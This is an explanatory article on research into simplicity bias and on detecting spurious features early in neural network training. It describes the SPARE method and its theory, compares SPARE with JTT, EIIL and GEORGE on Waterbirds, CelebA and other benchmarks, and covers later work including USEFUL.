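# Baharan Mirzasoleiman on simplicity bias and identifying spurious features early in training

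## Spurious features, simplicity bias and the methods in use before SPARE

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training, the standard way of fitting a neural network, to find simple solutions first, or only simple solutions. Baharan Mirzasoleiman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studies how this bias affects which features of the data a network learns. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2024), Yu Yang and Eric Gan of UCLA, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite of Google DeepMind, and Mirzasoleiman study spurious features, which go with a class in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. They prove that if such a feature is strong and closely correlated with the class, the network's outputs separate the examples that have it from the others early in training. They build a correction method,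 SPARE ("separate early and resample"), on this result. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), Yihao Xue, Siddharth Joshi and Gan of UCLA, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, and Mirzasoleiman study contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matched examples similar representations. They identify simplicity bias as a key factor when such a network loses features it ought to keep.

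### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of this research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature because it predicts the class in both training and testing. The background, water or land, is a spurious feature because it correlates with the class in the training images but may not at test time. Each combination of class and background defines a group of images, and the four groups are very unequal in size.

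The table gives the size of each group. It also gives the test accuracy that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured in each group after ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training examples and makes no correction for groups. (The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.)

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
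|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

In each class, the spurious correlation holds for about 95% of the images (the majority group) and fails for the other 5% (the minority group). A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and every minority image wrong. Average accuracy barely reflects that failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

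In Yang and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 62.6% worst-group accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of it. Worst-group accuracy depends considerably on training settings, and Liu and colleagues got 72.6% by tuning theirs for the worst group. All these experiments still show a gap of about 25 points or more between average and worst-group accuracy.

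Two further results from Sagawa and colleagues show that the gap is related to how long the network trains. When they trained a network to convergence, it classified every training image correctly, including the minority images, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. It had fitted the minority images without learning enough from them to classify new ones reliably. When they stopped training after a few epochs (passes through the training data), average test accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what a classifier that used only the background would score.

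### Simplicity bias, good and bad

For some years, researchers saw simplicity bias as helpful. Large networks trained on real data do well on new data, even though they have enough capacity to fit purely random training labels and classical theory predicts that such models will do badly. One proposed explanation was that gradient descent steers networks towards simple functions even when nobody restricts their capacity, and that this bias keeps oversized models from overfitting.

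Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, made the idea precise for the start of training. They showed that, with high probability, a two-layer network trained by gradient descent makes nearly the same predictions as a suitable linear model trained alongside it at the same learning rate η. This holds for the first *c*·*d* log *d*/η steps, where *d* is the input dimension and *c* is a constant, provided that the number of hidden units and the number of training examples are both at least of order *d*^(1+α) for some constant α between 0 and 1/4. The mean squared difference between the predictions shrinks as a power of *d*, and the agreement extends to new inputs from the same distribution.

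The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. At initialisation this matrix is close to the linear model's, and Hu and colleagues show that it stays close throughout the window. For well-conditioned data, the window is long enough for the linear model to nearly reach its best performance. So the network first learns roughly the best linear rule, and only afterwards makes much use of its non-linear capacity.

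The theorem assumes squared loss, a particular random initialisation and inputs with well-behaved statistics, and it isn't clear that photographs of birds meet the last condition. Hu and colleagues argue, with supporting experiments, that the pattern also holds in deeper and convolutional networks. The theorem doesn't establish whether the early rule is a good one or whether the network ever moves past it.

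Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found cases where simplicity bias doesn't help networks generalise. Their example is a classifier for white swans and bears. Colour is enough to classify nearly all of them except polar bears, while shape is harder to compute but could classify almost all of them correctly. They built datasets in which they could rank features by simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that makes the best possible use of it. A feature whose classes can be separated by one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in five or seven bands.

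To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one feature's values across examples, which broke its link with the label, and measured performance again. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simplest feature but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones at once, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The same happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit, zero or one, on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard architectures classified these perfectly from the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. They also proved a version of the result for a one-hidden-layer network, showing that after a constant number of steps, the weight on a linear feature exceeds the weight on an equally predictive three-band feature by a factor of roughly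 √*d*.

In those experiments the simple feature was as predictive as the complex ones, so ignoring the complex ones did not lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature until it could predict only 95% of labels, and left the complex features at 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%. When that feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

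Most of this is compatible with the favourable view of simplicity bias. A simple feature that works on the training distribution also works on test data from that distribution, where people usually measure generalisation, and networks trained on Waterbirds reach 97% average accuracy. The harm appears when the mix of groups changes. Only the noisy-feature experiment contradicts the favourable view outright, because the bias lowers accuracy on the original distribution.

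It was less clear how far the finding extended beyond constructed data. Shah and colleagues hypothesised that real spurious features are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, suggest that balancing the groups may not fix the problem. They trained networks on groups of equal size, with no correlation between group and class, and the networks still favoured the easier group. The gap in accuracy was wider than when they trained on each group separately.

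### Guessing the groups

If every training image has a group label, a fairly direct remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO with early stopping brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. But labelling every example is expensive and requires knowing the spurious feature. Group inference methods try to guess the groups instead. They first train an ordinary network, which picks up the spurious correlation, and then use its behaviour to sort the training examples.

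In Just Train Twice (JTT), Liu and colleagues train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and collect every training example it misclassifies. They then train a second network on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times and includes all the others once. Training of the first network has to stop at the right moment, because a network trained for too long fits every example and leaves no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

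GEORGE, the method Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), uses a network's internal representations to find groups within each class. A network's prediction is a fixed function of its final-layer features, so if it does worse on one kind of example than on another in the same class, the two kinds must have somewhat different features. Sohoni and colleagues train a network to the end, take the activations of its second-to-last layer, compress them to fewer dimensions and cluster them within each class. They then run group DRO with the clusters as groups. Across four image datasets, this cut the worst-case error rate by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true group labels.

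*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, a method based on the idea that a trustworthy representation should be invariant. Given an input's representation, the probability of each class should be the same in every part of the data. EIIL takes an ordinary trained network as a reference and searches for the split of the training set into two parts that most violates this condition.

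Suppose the reference network uses only the background. The most damaging split then puts the images where bird and background agree in one part and the 240 where they disagree in the other, because this separates waterbirds from landbirds within each background. Creager and colleagues prove that this split is optimal for a purely spurious reference model. In practice, they give each example an adjustable probability of belonging to each part, tune those probabilities by gradient ascent, and use the resulting parts as the groups for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.3% to 78.7%.

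EIIL depends on the reference network having learned the spurious feature. On a coloured-digit task where shape predicted the label better than colour did, the reference network learned shape and EIIL failed. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better splits from networks they had not fully trained. They suspected, in a footnote, that this was because ordinary training picks up easy features such as background colour early on.

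### What the SPARE authors found wrong

Yang and colleagues found that JTT and EIIL place many minority examples on the majority side, so the second stage of training down-weights them instead of up-weighting them. JTT's published figures for Waterbirds support this. Its set of mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land but only about 37% of the landbirds on water, a figure calculated from the reported proportions. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, a majority group.

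Liu and colleagues attributed that last fact to waterbirds being the rarer class. Including those images helped, as worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7% when they were removed from the set. But a misclassified example may be a minority example or may just belong to an uncommon class. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where hair colour is the class and gender is the spurious feature. The groups that JTT and EIIL inferred followed hair colour more closely than gender. On a nine-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, one of EIIL's two parts contained only images that the reference network got wrong, so EIIL was in effect doing what JTT does. In realistic data, such images are likely to include outliers and mislabelled examples.

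A second fault follows from the first, because if the inferred minority is too small, the second stage has to weight it very heavily to cancel the spurious correlation. For CelebA, JTT repeats about a tenth of the training set 50 times, which makes the training set roughly six times as large. Repeating it also amplifies any weaker correlation within that tenth, so the network may swap one spurious feature for another.

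Yang and colleagues also object that these methods rely on a validation set with group labels to decide when to infer the groups and how much weight to give them. They are clearly right about JTT. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is no better than ordinary training. The labelled set can be small (119 images were enough on Waterbirds), but someone has to know which spurious feature to label. The objection seems too broad for GEORGE, because Sohoni and colleagues don't need group labels to choose the number of clusters or the final model. They choose the number of clusters with a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, and the final model by its accuracy on the worst inferred cluster.

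The need for tuning also reflects a gap in theory. Liu and colleagues listed as an open question why early-stopped networks "seem to consistently latch onto" spurious correlations. Without an answer, there was no principled way to choose the epoch at which to look for the groups.

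## When a network's early outputs reveal a spurious feature

Yang and colleagues use a simplified model of the data to work out when to look for the groups. In their model, every input is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and random noise. All examples of a class have the same core feature, while a spurious feature can occur in either class. In this model, a Waterbirds picture would be a fixed landbird or waterbird pattern, plus a fixed land or water pattern, plus noise. The features are vectors at right angles to each other, so a network can learn one without learning the others. The labels are +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Gradient descent trains a network with one hidden layer, starting from random weights, to minimize the squared error between its output and the label.

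### The first phase

Theorem 4.1 concerns each feature's contribution, which is the network's output when the input is that feature alone. It builds on Hu and colleagues' result that such a network at first behaves almost like a linear model, whose training is easy to analyze by hand.

At the start, the output is zero for every example, so each example's error is as large as its label. A step of gradient descent adds to the linear model's weights a small multiple of label times input, averaged over the training set. Every example of a class pushes the same way along that class's core feature. Along a spurious feature, examples from the two classes push in opposite directions and partly cancel. While the outputs are small, the errors barely change, so *t* steps have about *t* times the effect of one. For class *c*, the contributions therefore grow at these rates:

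- core feature: ‖v_c‖² × n_c/n
- spurious feature: ‖v_s‖² × (n_{c,s} − n_{c′,s})/n

Here ‖v‖ is the size of a feature, n is the number of training examples and n_c is the number in class *c*. Of the examples with spurious feature *s*, n_{c,s} are in class *c* and n_{c′,s} are in the other class. Both rates have the same multiplier, 2ηζ²/d, where η is the learning rate, d is the input dimension and ζ is the average slope of the activation function at initialisation. The formulas hold with high probability for on the order of √(d^(1−α)/η) steps, with an error that shrinks as d grows. The constant α and the minimum numbers of examples and hidden units are the same as in Hu and colleagues' theorem.

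Corollary 4.2 applies this to groups. Within a class, the core feature contributes the same amount to every output, so differences between outputs come from the spurious feature and the noise. If every majority group has at least K examples and every minority group has at most k, the spurious feature moves majority examples towards their label at a rate of at least ‖v_s‖²(K − k)/n. If a minority example's spurious feature is typical of the other class, it moves the example away from its label at least as fast. Minority examples whose spurious feature is typical of neither class end up in between.

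For example, suppose that birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds are features of equal size and that there is no noise. Using the group counts, the bird in a landbird image contributes 3,682/4,795 = 0.77 and a land background contributes (3,498 − 56)/4,795 = 0.72. The table gives the contributions for all four groups in the same arbitrary units, with positive numbers for contributions towards the true class.

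| Group | From the bird | From the background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.49 |
| Landbird on water | 0.77 | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |

In both classes, the majority and minority groups' scores are 0.90 apart. The corollary guarantees a gap of only 0.36, because it uses the smaller majority group and the larger minority group for both classes. The split is visible only within a class, because landbirds on water, a minority group, score higher than waterbirds on water, a majority group.

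The table leaves out a constant for each class. Because landbirds are more common, the network can also learn a lean towards "landbird", which raises both landbird rows and lowers both waterbird rows. This doesn't change the gap within a class, but it does change which images the network gets wrong. Without the lean, the network misclassifies only the waterbirds on land. A strong enough lean makes it misclassify the waterbirds on water too. JTT's set of mistakes had roughly this make-up, though the resemblance may be partly coincidence, because JTT trains its first network for much longer than this phase lasts. Still, it suggests why mistakes are a worse guide to the groups than outputs compared within a class.

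When the features are equal in size, the background can't contribute more than the bird, because n_{c,s} is never larger than n_c, but the groups still separate here. For the background to contribute more, its squared size would have to be 7% larger than the bird's for landbirds and 27% larger for waterbirds. Yang and colleagues' summary of this phase calls for a spurious feature larger than the core feature, but their corollary instead requires K − k to be large enough for the gap to stand out from the noise. That noise includes noise in the core feature, so the groups blur when birds vary a lot in appearance.

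### The second phase

After on the order of d log d/η steps, the linear model has converged, and how much each feature contributes to the output depends on the noise-to-signal ratio R, which is how much a feature varies relative to its size. Theorem 4.3 assumes balanced classes and minority groups that make up a vanishing share of the data. Under these assumptions, the core feature contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output for a majority example, where R_s and R_c are the ratios for the spurious and core features.

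In the majority groups, both features predict the label perfectly, so the model could rely on either. Giving weight to a feature also adds that feature's noise to the output, which raises the loss. A model that uses only the spurious features has a loss of at most about R_s². The best model's loss can be no higher, so it can put little weight on a noisy core feature.

Suppose the core feature's noise is as large as the feature itself (R_c = 1) and the spurious feature's noise is a tenth of its size (R_s = 0.1). The core feature then contributes at most 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. This bound is loose, since solving the least-squares problem directly for the majority examples gives core and spurious contributions in the ratio R_s² to R_c², here 1 to 100. If the spurious feature is half as noisy as the core feature, the bound is 0.71, which rules out very little, while the direct solution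 gives a ratio of 1 to 4.

Yang and colleagues illustrate both phases on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. Their version groups the ten digits in pairs to make five classes, and 99.5% of the training images in each class have that class's colour. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and looked at one class whose usual colour is red. Up to the second epoch, red almost completely determined the network's output on the majority group, as Theorem 4.3 predicts. The outputs also separated the majority images from the minority images, and separated the minority images by colour (yellow, purple, blue and green). On Waterbirds, the network's output hardly changed when it was given only the background, but changed a lot when it was given only the bird.

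These cases are favourable because a flat colour is about as simple as a visual feature can be, and a 99.5% correlation is stronger than the 95% in Waterbirds.

### What the proofs assume

Theorems 4.1 and 4.3 concern the network's output on a single feature, such as a background with no bird. Training never includes such an input, so Hu and colleagues' result is not enough to prove the theorems. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the linear approximation also holds on isolated features. They checked this on Colored MNIST by comparing a two-layer network with a linear model on whole images, on colours alone and on digits alone, and found that the two were close.

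Corollary 4.2, the result that SPARE uses, doesn't depend on this assumption, since it only concerns outputs on training examples. It allows for a small fraction of exceptions. The proof derives that fraction from an average over the whole training set, so the corollary guarantees little about a minority group small enough to consist entirely of exceptions.

All three results also require any two training inputs to be nearly at right angles. Two pictures from the same group share both features, so the features must make up a small part of each input and noise the rest. Photographs whose background fills most of the frame seem unlikely to meet this condition. The proofs cover two classes, squared loss and one hidden layer. For other losses and for unbalanced classes, Yang and colleagues rely on experiments.

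### When the spurious feature is not much simpler

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested group inference on data where they could control how complex each feature was. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the label through a core function, and a spurious function of another set agrees with the label in most examples.

Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of function. A parity function multiplies all its positions together, so using only some of them doesn't help a network predict the result. A staircase function adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and takes the sign of the total. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, which they argue is closer to how networks learn real data.

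They stopped training after every epoch, ran JTT and SPARE on the network, and compared the minority group each method inferred with the true one. They used SpuCo, a code library by Mirzasoleiman, Yang and others, so a faulty reimplementation of SPARE is unlikely to explain the results. They measured agreement with the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in either, which is 1 for a perfect match.

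When both functions were parities and the spurious one was much simpler, both methods found the minority group. They did much worse on two harder datasets:

- **Hard staircase:** the spurious staircase has 10 steps and the core staircase 14, with 90% agreement and 60,000 examples.
- **Hard Domino:** each image joins a cat or a dog (the core feature) to a truck or a car (the spurious feature), with 95% agreement.

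On both datasets, the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. Qiu and colleagues then took the best groups from any epoch and trained a second network with the inferred minority upsampled. Its worst-group accuracy was close to chance, at 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the uncorrected networks had scored 0.56 and 0.375 at predicting the core feature across balanced groups. Every group inference method in the final comparison scored lower than the uncorrected networks. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data gave 0.62 and 0.55, so the networks had learned a fair amount about the core feature.

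These datasets seem to fall outside the theorems' conditions. Pictures of trucks and cars vary about as much as pictures of cats and dogs, so there is little reason to expect R_s to be far below R_c. Staircase functions aren't fixed vectors. Both staircases also begin with a single position that a linear model can use, which helps explain why the networks learned the two features at the same time.

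This defends the theorems but is less help to someone with an unfamiliar dataset. The correlation is as strong in Hard Domino as in Waterbirds, so its strength wouldn't have been a warning. Estimating R_s and R_c requires isolating both features, and anyone who can isolate the spurious feature could probably label the groups directly. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are biased towards very simple spurious features. If so, good results on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST mostly show that early outputs reveal that kind of feature.

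### Later theory on what a network learns first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition similar to the one in Theorem 4.1, but for the logistic loss that classifiers commonly use. They assume a very wide network in which separate parts process the core and spurious features. The spurious feature initially grows faster when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where α is the majority's share of the data and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At a majority share of 95%, the spurious feature must be more than about 11% stronger than the core feature.

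When the condition holds, the loss on minority examples rises at first while the loss on majority examples falls. Even when it fails, the gap between the groups grows at a rate of β_s(2α − 1) as long as α is above one half. A method that only compares outputs therefore doesn't need the stronger condition, but JTT does because it collects mistakes. Fazla and Hashemi also separated the bird from the background in Waterbirds images of landbirds on land. The outputs for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone.

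Both analyses treat the network as nearly linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop that simplification in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the label depends on whether two positions of the input agree, which no linear rule can predict, while a third position matches the label in all but the minority examples. They prove that the network learns the third position first, and exponentially fast. Measured relative to the true label, the outputs soon cluster around one value for majority examples and its negative for minority examples, clearly separating the two groups.

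If the minority's share of the data shrinks fast enough as the input dimension grows, the spurious feature then suppresses the core feature. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even when the network has enough data to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. For a fixed minority share, the proof covers only the early phase of training. In simulations with a large enough minority, the core feature later overtook the spurious one, though the network kept both.

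The smaller the minority, the longer a network takes to learn the core feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single neuron, the core feature grows about a third as fast with a 1% minority as with a 5% minority. Qiu and colleagues had similarly found that once a network has fully learned a spurious feature that agrees with 95% of labels, the gradient towards the core feature is 19% of what it would be without the correlation. A strong correlation therefore leaves more time to detect the network's reliance on the spurious feature.

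Bombari and Mondelli (2025) measure simplicity differently in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They call a spurious feature simple when most of its variation lies in a few directions, as it might for a uniform blue background. When they spread out the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, a regression model relied less on the backgrounds. In their theory, linear regression with ample data and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) learns essentially no spurious correlation, but adding some regularisation makes it learn one. They note that stopping training early is related to such a penalty, which is another reason to expect spurious features in models early in training.

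The amount of data and the training algorithm also affect which features a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once it has enough data for the better predictions to justify the added complexity. Networks followed this sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a widely used variant that adapts the step size for each weight, on Qiu and colleagues' staircase data. Networks trained with Adam learned more of the core feature and kept less of the spurious one. Yang and colleagues proved their theorems for plain gradient descent, so the early separation they predict may be weaker in networks trained with Adam.

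## Finding and correcting spurious features with SPARE

SPARE uses the early separation of outputs to sort the training examples, and then trains on a sample in which small clusters appear more often. Yang and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for a few epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output, with k-means or a similar algorithm.
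3. Choose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which is near 1 when the clusters are tight and lie far apart.
4. Give each example the weight (1/cluster size)^λ.
5. Train with mini-batches in which an example's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.

The training set stays the same size, so the second stage takes no longer than ordinary training. Clustering with k-means adds little time, taking 0.07 seconds on Waterbirds and 32 seconds on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces.

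### The epoch, the layer and λ

The theory predicts that the separation happens near the start of training but doesn't specify which epoch. To find one, Yang and colleagues clustered the validation images early in training and compared the clusters with the labelled groups. They chose the epoch with the highest recall on the worst-recovered group. This was epoch 1 for CelebA and epoch 2 for Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet for every dataset except Colored MNIST. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights took longer, and its spurious clusters were clear at epoch 8.

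The separation result (Corollary 4.2) concerns the network's final outputs, which SPARE clusters on three of the four benchmarks. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues instead clustered the activations of the second-to-last layer because this improved worst-group accuracy more. They suspect that more complex images need a higher-dimensional representation. The corollary doesn't cover this variant, which is close to what GEORGE does at the end of training.

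The exponent λ controls how strongly the sampling favours small clusters. Each example in a cluster of m examples has weight (1/m)^λ, so the cluster's total weight is m^(1−λ). With λ = 1 the total is 1 for any m, so examples are drawn from every cluster equally often. With λ = 2 the total is 1/m, and with λ = 3 it is 1/m², so smaller clusters are sampled more often than larger ones.

Yang and colleagues set λ for each class to 1 if its silhouette score is at least 0.9 and to 2 or 3 otherwise. All five Colored MNIST classes scored above 0.97 and got λ = 1. The rule doesn't determine whether to use 2 or 3. A Waterbirds class with a score of 0.758 got 3, while a CelebA class with a score of 0.757 got 2. They describe the sampling as free of tuning but don't explain this difference.

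The Waterbirds setting, λ = 3, would look extreme if the clusters matched the true groups. It would favour landbirds on water over landbirds on land by (3,498/184)², or about 361 to 1, and the network would hardly ever train on a landbird on land. A high λ makes more sense when the clusters are impure. Suppose that a tenth of the landbirds on land end up in the small cluster, which then holds about 350 of them and the 184 landbirds on water. Landbirds on water then make up only 17% of the landbirds drawn with λ = 1, but 34% with λ = 3. When applying SPARE to new data, it therefore makes sense to check the cluster sizes before raising λ above 1.

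### Results on four benchmarks

In CelebA, where the classes are blond and dark hair, the smallest group is blond men. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. The background is also urban or country, and the object is either urban (a fireplug or stop sign) or country (a cow or horse). Each feature matches the car's class in 95% of the training images.

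The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent from Yang and colleagues' comparison. Correct-n-Contrast is based on contrastive learning. Only group DRO uses the true group of every training example.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| GEORGE | 76.4 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 35.2 |
| EIIL | 72.8 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |
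| JTT | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 77.4 | 88.5 | 88.8 | – |
| SPARE | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 75.2 |

SPARE outperforms the best rival that doesn't use training group labels by 5.6, 3.1, 1.5 and 21.1 points. Its average accuracy is also higher than that of most rivals. On Waterbirds, for example, it reaches 96.2%, compared with 90.9% for Correct-n-Contrast. The rivals' figures for Colored MNIST and UrbanCars come from earlier papers, so those methods did not get the same tuning as SPARE.

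SPARE's largest lead, on UrbanCars, depends on a figure that is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Yang and colleagues calculate worst-group accuracy on this dataset, rather than measuring it directly, by taking the average accuracy and subtracting the largest drop that occurs when the background, the object or both don't match the class. This gives 95.9 − 40.1 = 55.8 for JTT and 95.5 − 44.9 = 50.6 for EIIL, which match the table. For SPARE it gives 96.6 − 8.9 = 87.7, but the table has 76.9. One of SPARE's figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. SPARE ranks first either way, with a lead of 21 points using 76.9 or 32 points using 87.7.

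UrbanCars is hard for the older methods because correcting one spurious feature makes a network rely more on another. When JTT inferred its groups after one epoch, accuracy fell by 8.1 points on images with the wrong background and by 13.3 on images with the wrong object. When it inferred them after two epochs, the drop for the object shrank to 5.3 points but the drop for the background grew to 23.3. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* takes its name from this pattern. SPARE's drops were 5.3 points for the background and 3.1 for the object.

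On Waterbirds, SPARE took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for ordinary training, 4 hours 25 minutes for Correct-n-Contrast and 9 hours 5 minutes for JTT.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks with other methods using SPARE's Waterbirds groups, which separates the effect of the groups from that of the sampling. JTT's upsampling reached 86.2% with SPARE's groups, compared with 83.1% with its own. Group DRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's groups, compared with 83.5% with EIIL's and 76.2% with GEORGE's. SPARE's own sampling reached 91.6%, four points higher than Group DRO with the same groups.

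Yang and colleagues suggest that SPARE beats group DRO with true labels because those labels can be inaccurate and inferred groups can be more informative. On Waterbirds, though, the advantage more likely comes from SPARE's sampling, since in the same test group DRO did better with the true groups (89.9%) than with SPARE's (87.6%). Plain balancing of the true groups reached only 86.3%, so favouring the minority beyond the point of balance may help.

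### Working without group labels

In all four benchmarks, Yang and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the epoch. SPARE relies on these labels less than JTT, which needs them to compare fully trained networks, but someone still has to know the spurious feature in advance. They claim that SPARE can work without such a set because the theory limits the search to the first few epochs, but they give no benchmark score for SPARE without one. Other methods can do much worse without group-labelled validation data. In the comparison in *SAGE* (2026), JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with it and 40.6% without.

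The evidence for the claim comes from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, frog and insect. It had no known spurious feature and no group labels. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, clustered its outputs at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and looked at the clusters with the most misclassified images. The network had mistaken many frogs for insects. The insect class had split into two visibly different clusters, one full of green leaves. Heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction showed that the network still relied on the leaves at the end of training.

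They then labelled the backgrounds of the frog and insect images by hand to measure the correction. SPARE had found 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE, the next best method. After retraining, accuracy on minority insects rose from 91.7% to 92.9%, and on minority frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. JTT achieved the same gain on frogs, but its accuracy on minority insects dropped to 75.0%.

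SPARE's gain on frogs may amount to only three more correct answers. The frog accuracies in the comparison (69.2%, 80.8% and 92.3%) match 18, 21 and 24 correct answers out of 26, so the test set may have only 26 minority frogs. This is inferred from the percentages, which would also fit a multiple of 26.

It is also unclear whether upsampling frogs produced the gain. At epoch 8, the network correctly classified all 1,578 frogs in one cluster but only 11% of the 2,322 in the other. The weights favour the smaller cluster, which contains the frogs that the network had already learned. The improvement more likely came from the insect class, where the smaller cluster held the 7,026 insects that the network classified less accurately. Training on them more often would weaken the link between leaves and insects.

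The Restricted ImageNet results are stronger evidence that SPARE can discover a spurious feature than that it can correct one without supervision. A person had to look at the clusters and recognise the leaves. Yang and colleagues also compared the candidate epochs by the final network's average test accuracy, although they found that the choice of epoch made little difference for SPARE.

### USEFUL: the same idea for ordinary test data

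Mirzasoleiman's group later applied early clustering to a different problem. In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) asked whether weakening simplicity bias also helps when the test data have the same mix of examples as the training data. They started from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a variant of gradient descent. Before each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and it uses the gradient from there. SAM often improves test accuracy but doubles the computation needed for training.

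Nguyen and colleagues analysed a two-layer convolutional network trained on data with a strong feature in most examples and a weaker one in all of them. They proved that gradient descent and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) both learn the strong feature first, but that SAM learns the two features more evenly early in training. They then looked for a change to the data that would have a similar effect under ordinary gradient descent.

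Their method, USEFUL ("upsample early for uniform learning"), trains the network briefly and splits each class into two clusters by the network's output. It then duplicates every example in the cluster with the higher average loss and restarts training on the enlarged set. USEFUL favours this cluster because the network is slower to learn it, whereas SPARE would favour the smaller cluster. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, many of the duplicated images show an object that is small or partly out of the frame.

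Across five image datasets, USEFUL duplicated between 30% and 60% of the examples, so training took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as usual. It lowered test error on all five, with both ordinary gradient descent and SAM. Duplicating random examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 helped considerably less, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. On Waterbirds, USEFUL raised accuracy on a balanced test set by 5.8 points. The method assumes clean labels, which is a real restriction because a mislabelled image is likely to have a high loss and so be duplicated.

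### Later methods and harder data

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 provide little direct evidence about SPARE. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests a new method against eight others, including JTT, EIIL and GEORGE but not SPARE. Fazla and Hashemi also leave SPARE out of their main tables. The most informative outside test is still the one by Qiu and colleagues, in which SPARE failed on data with more complex spurious features.

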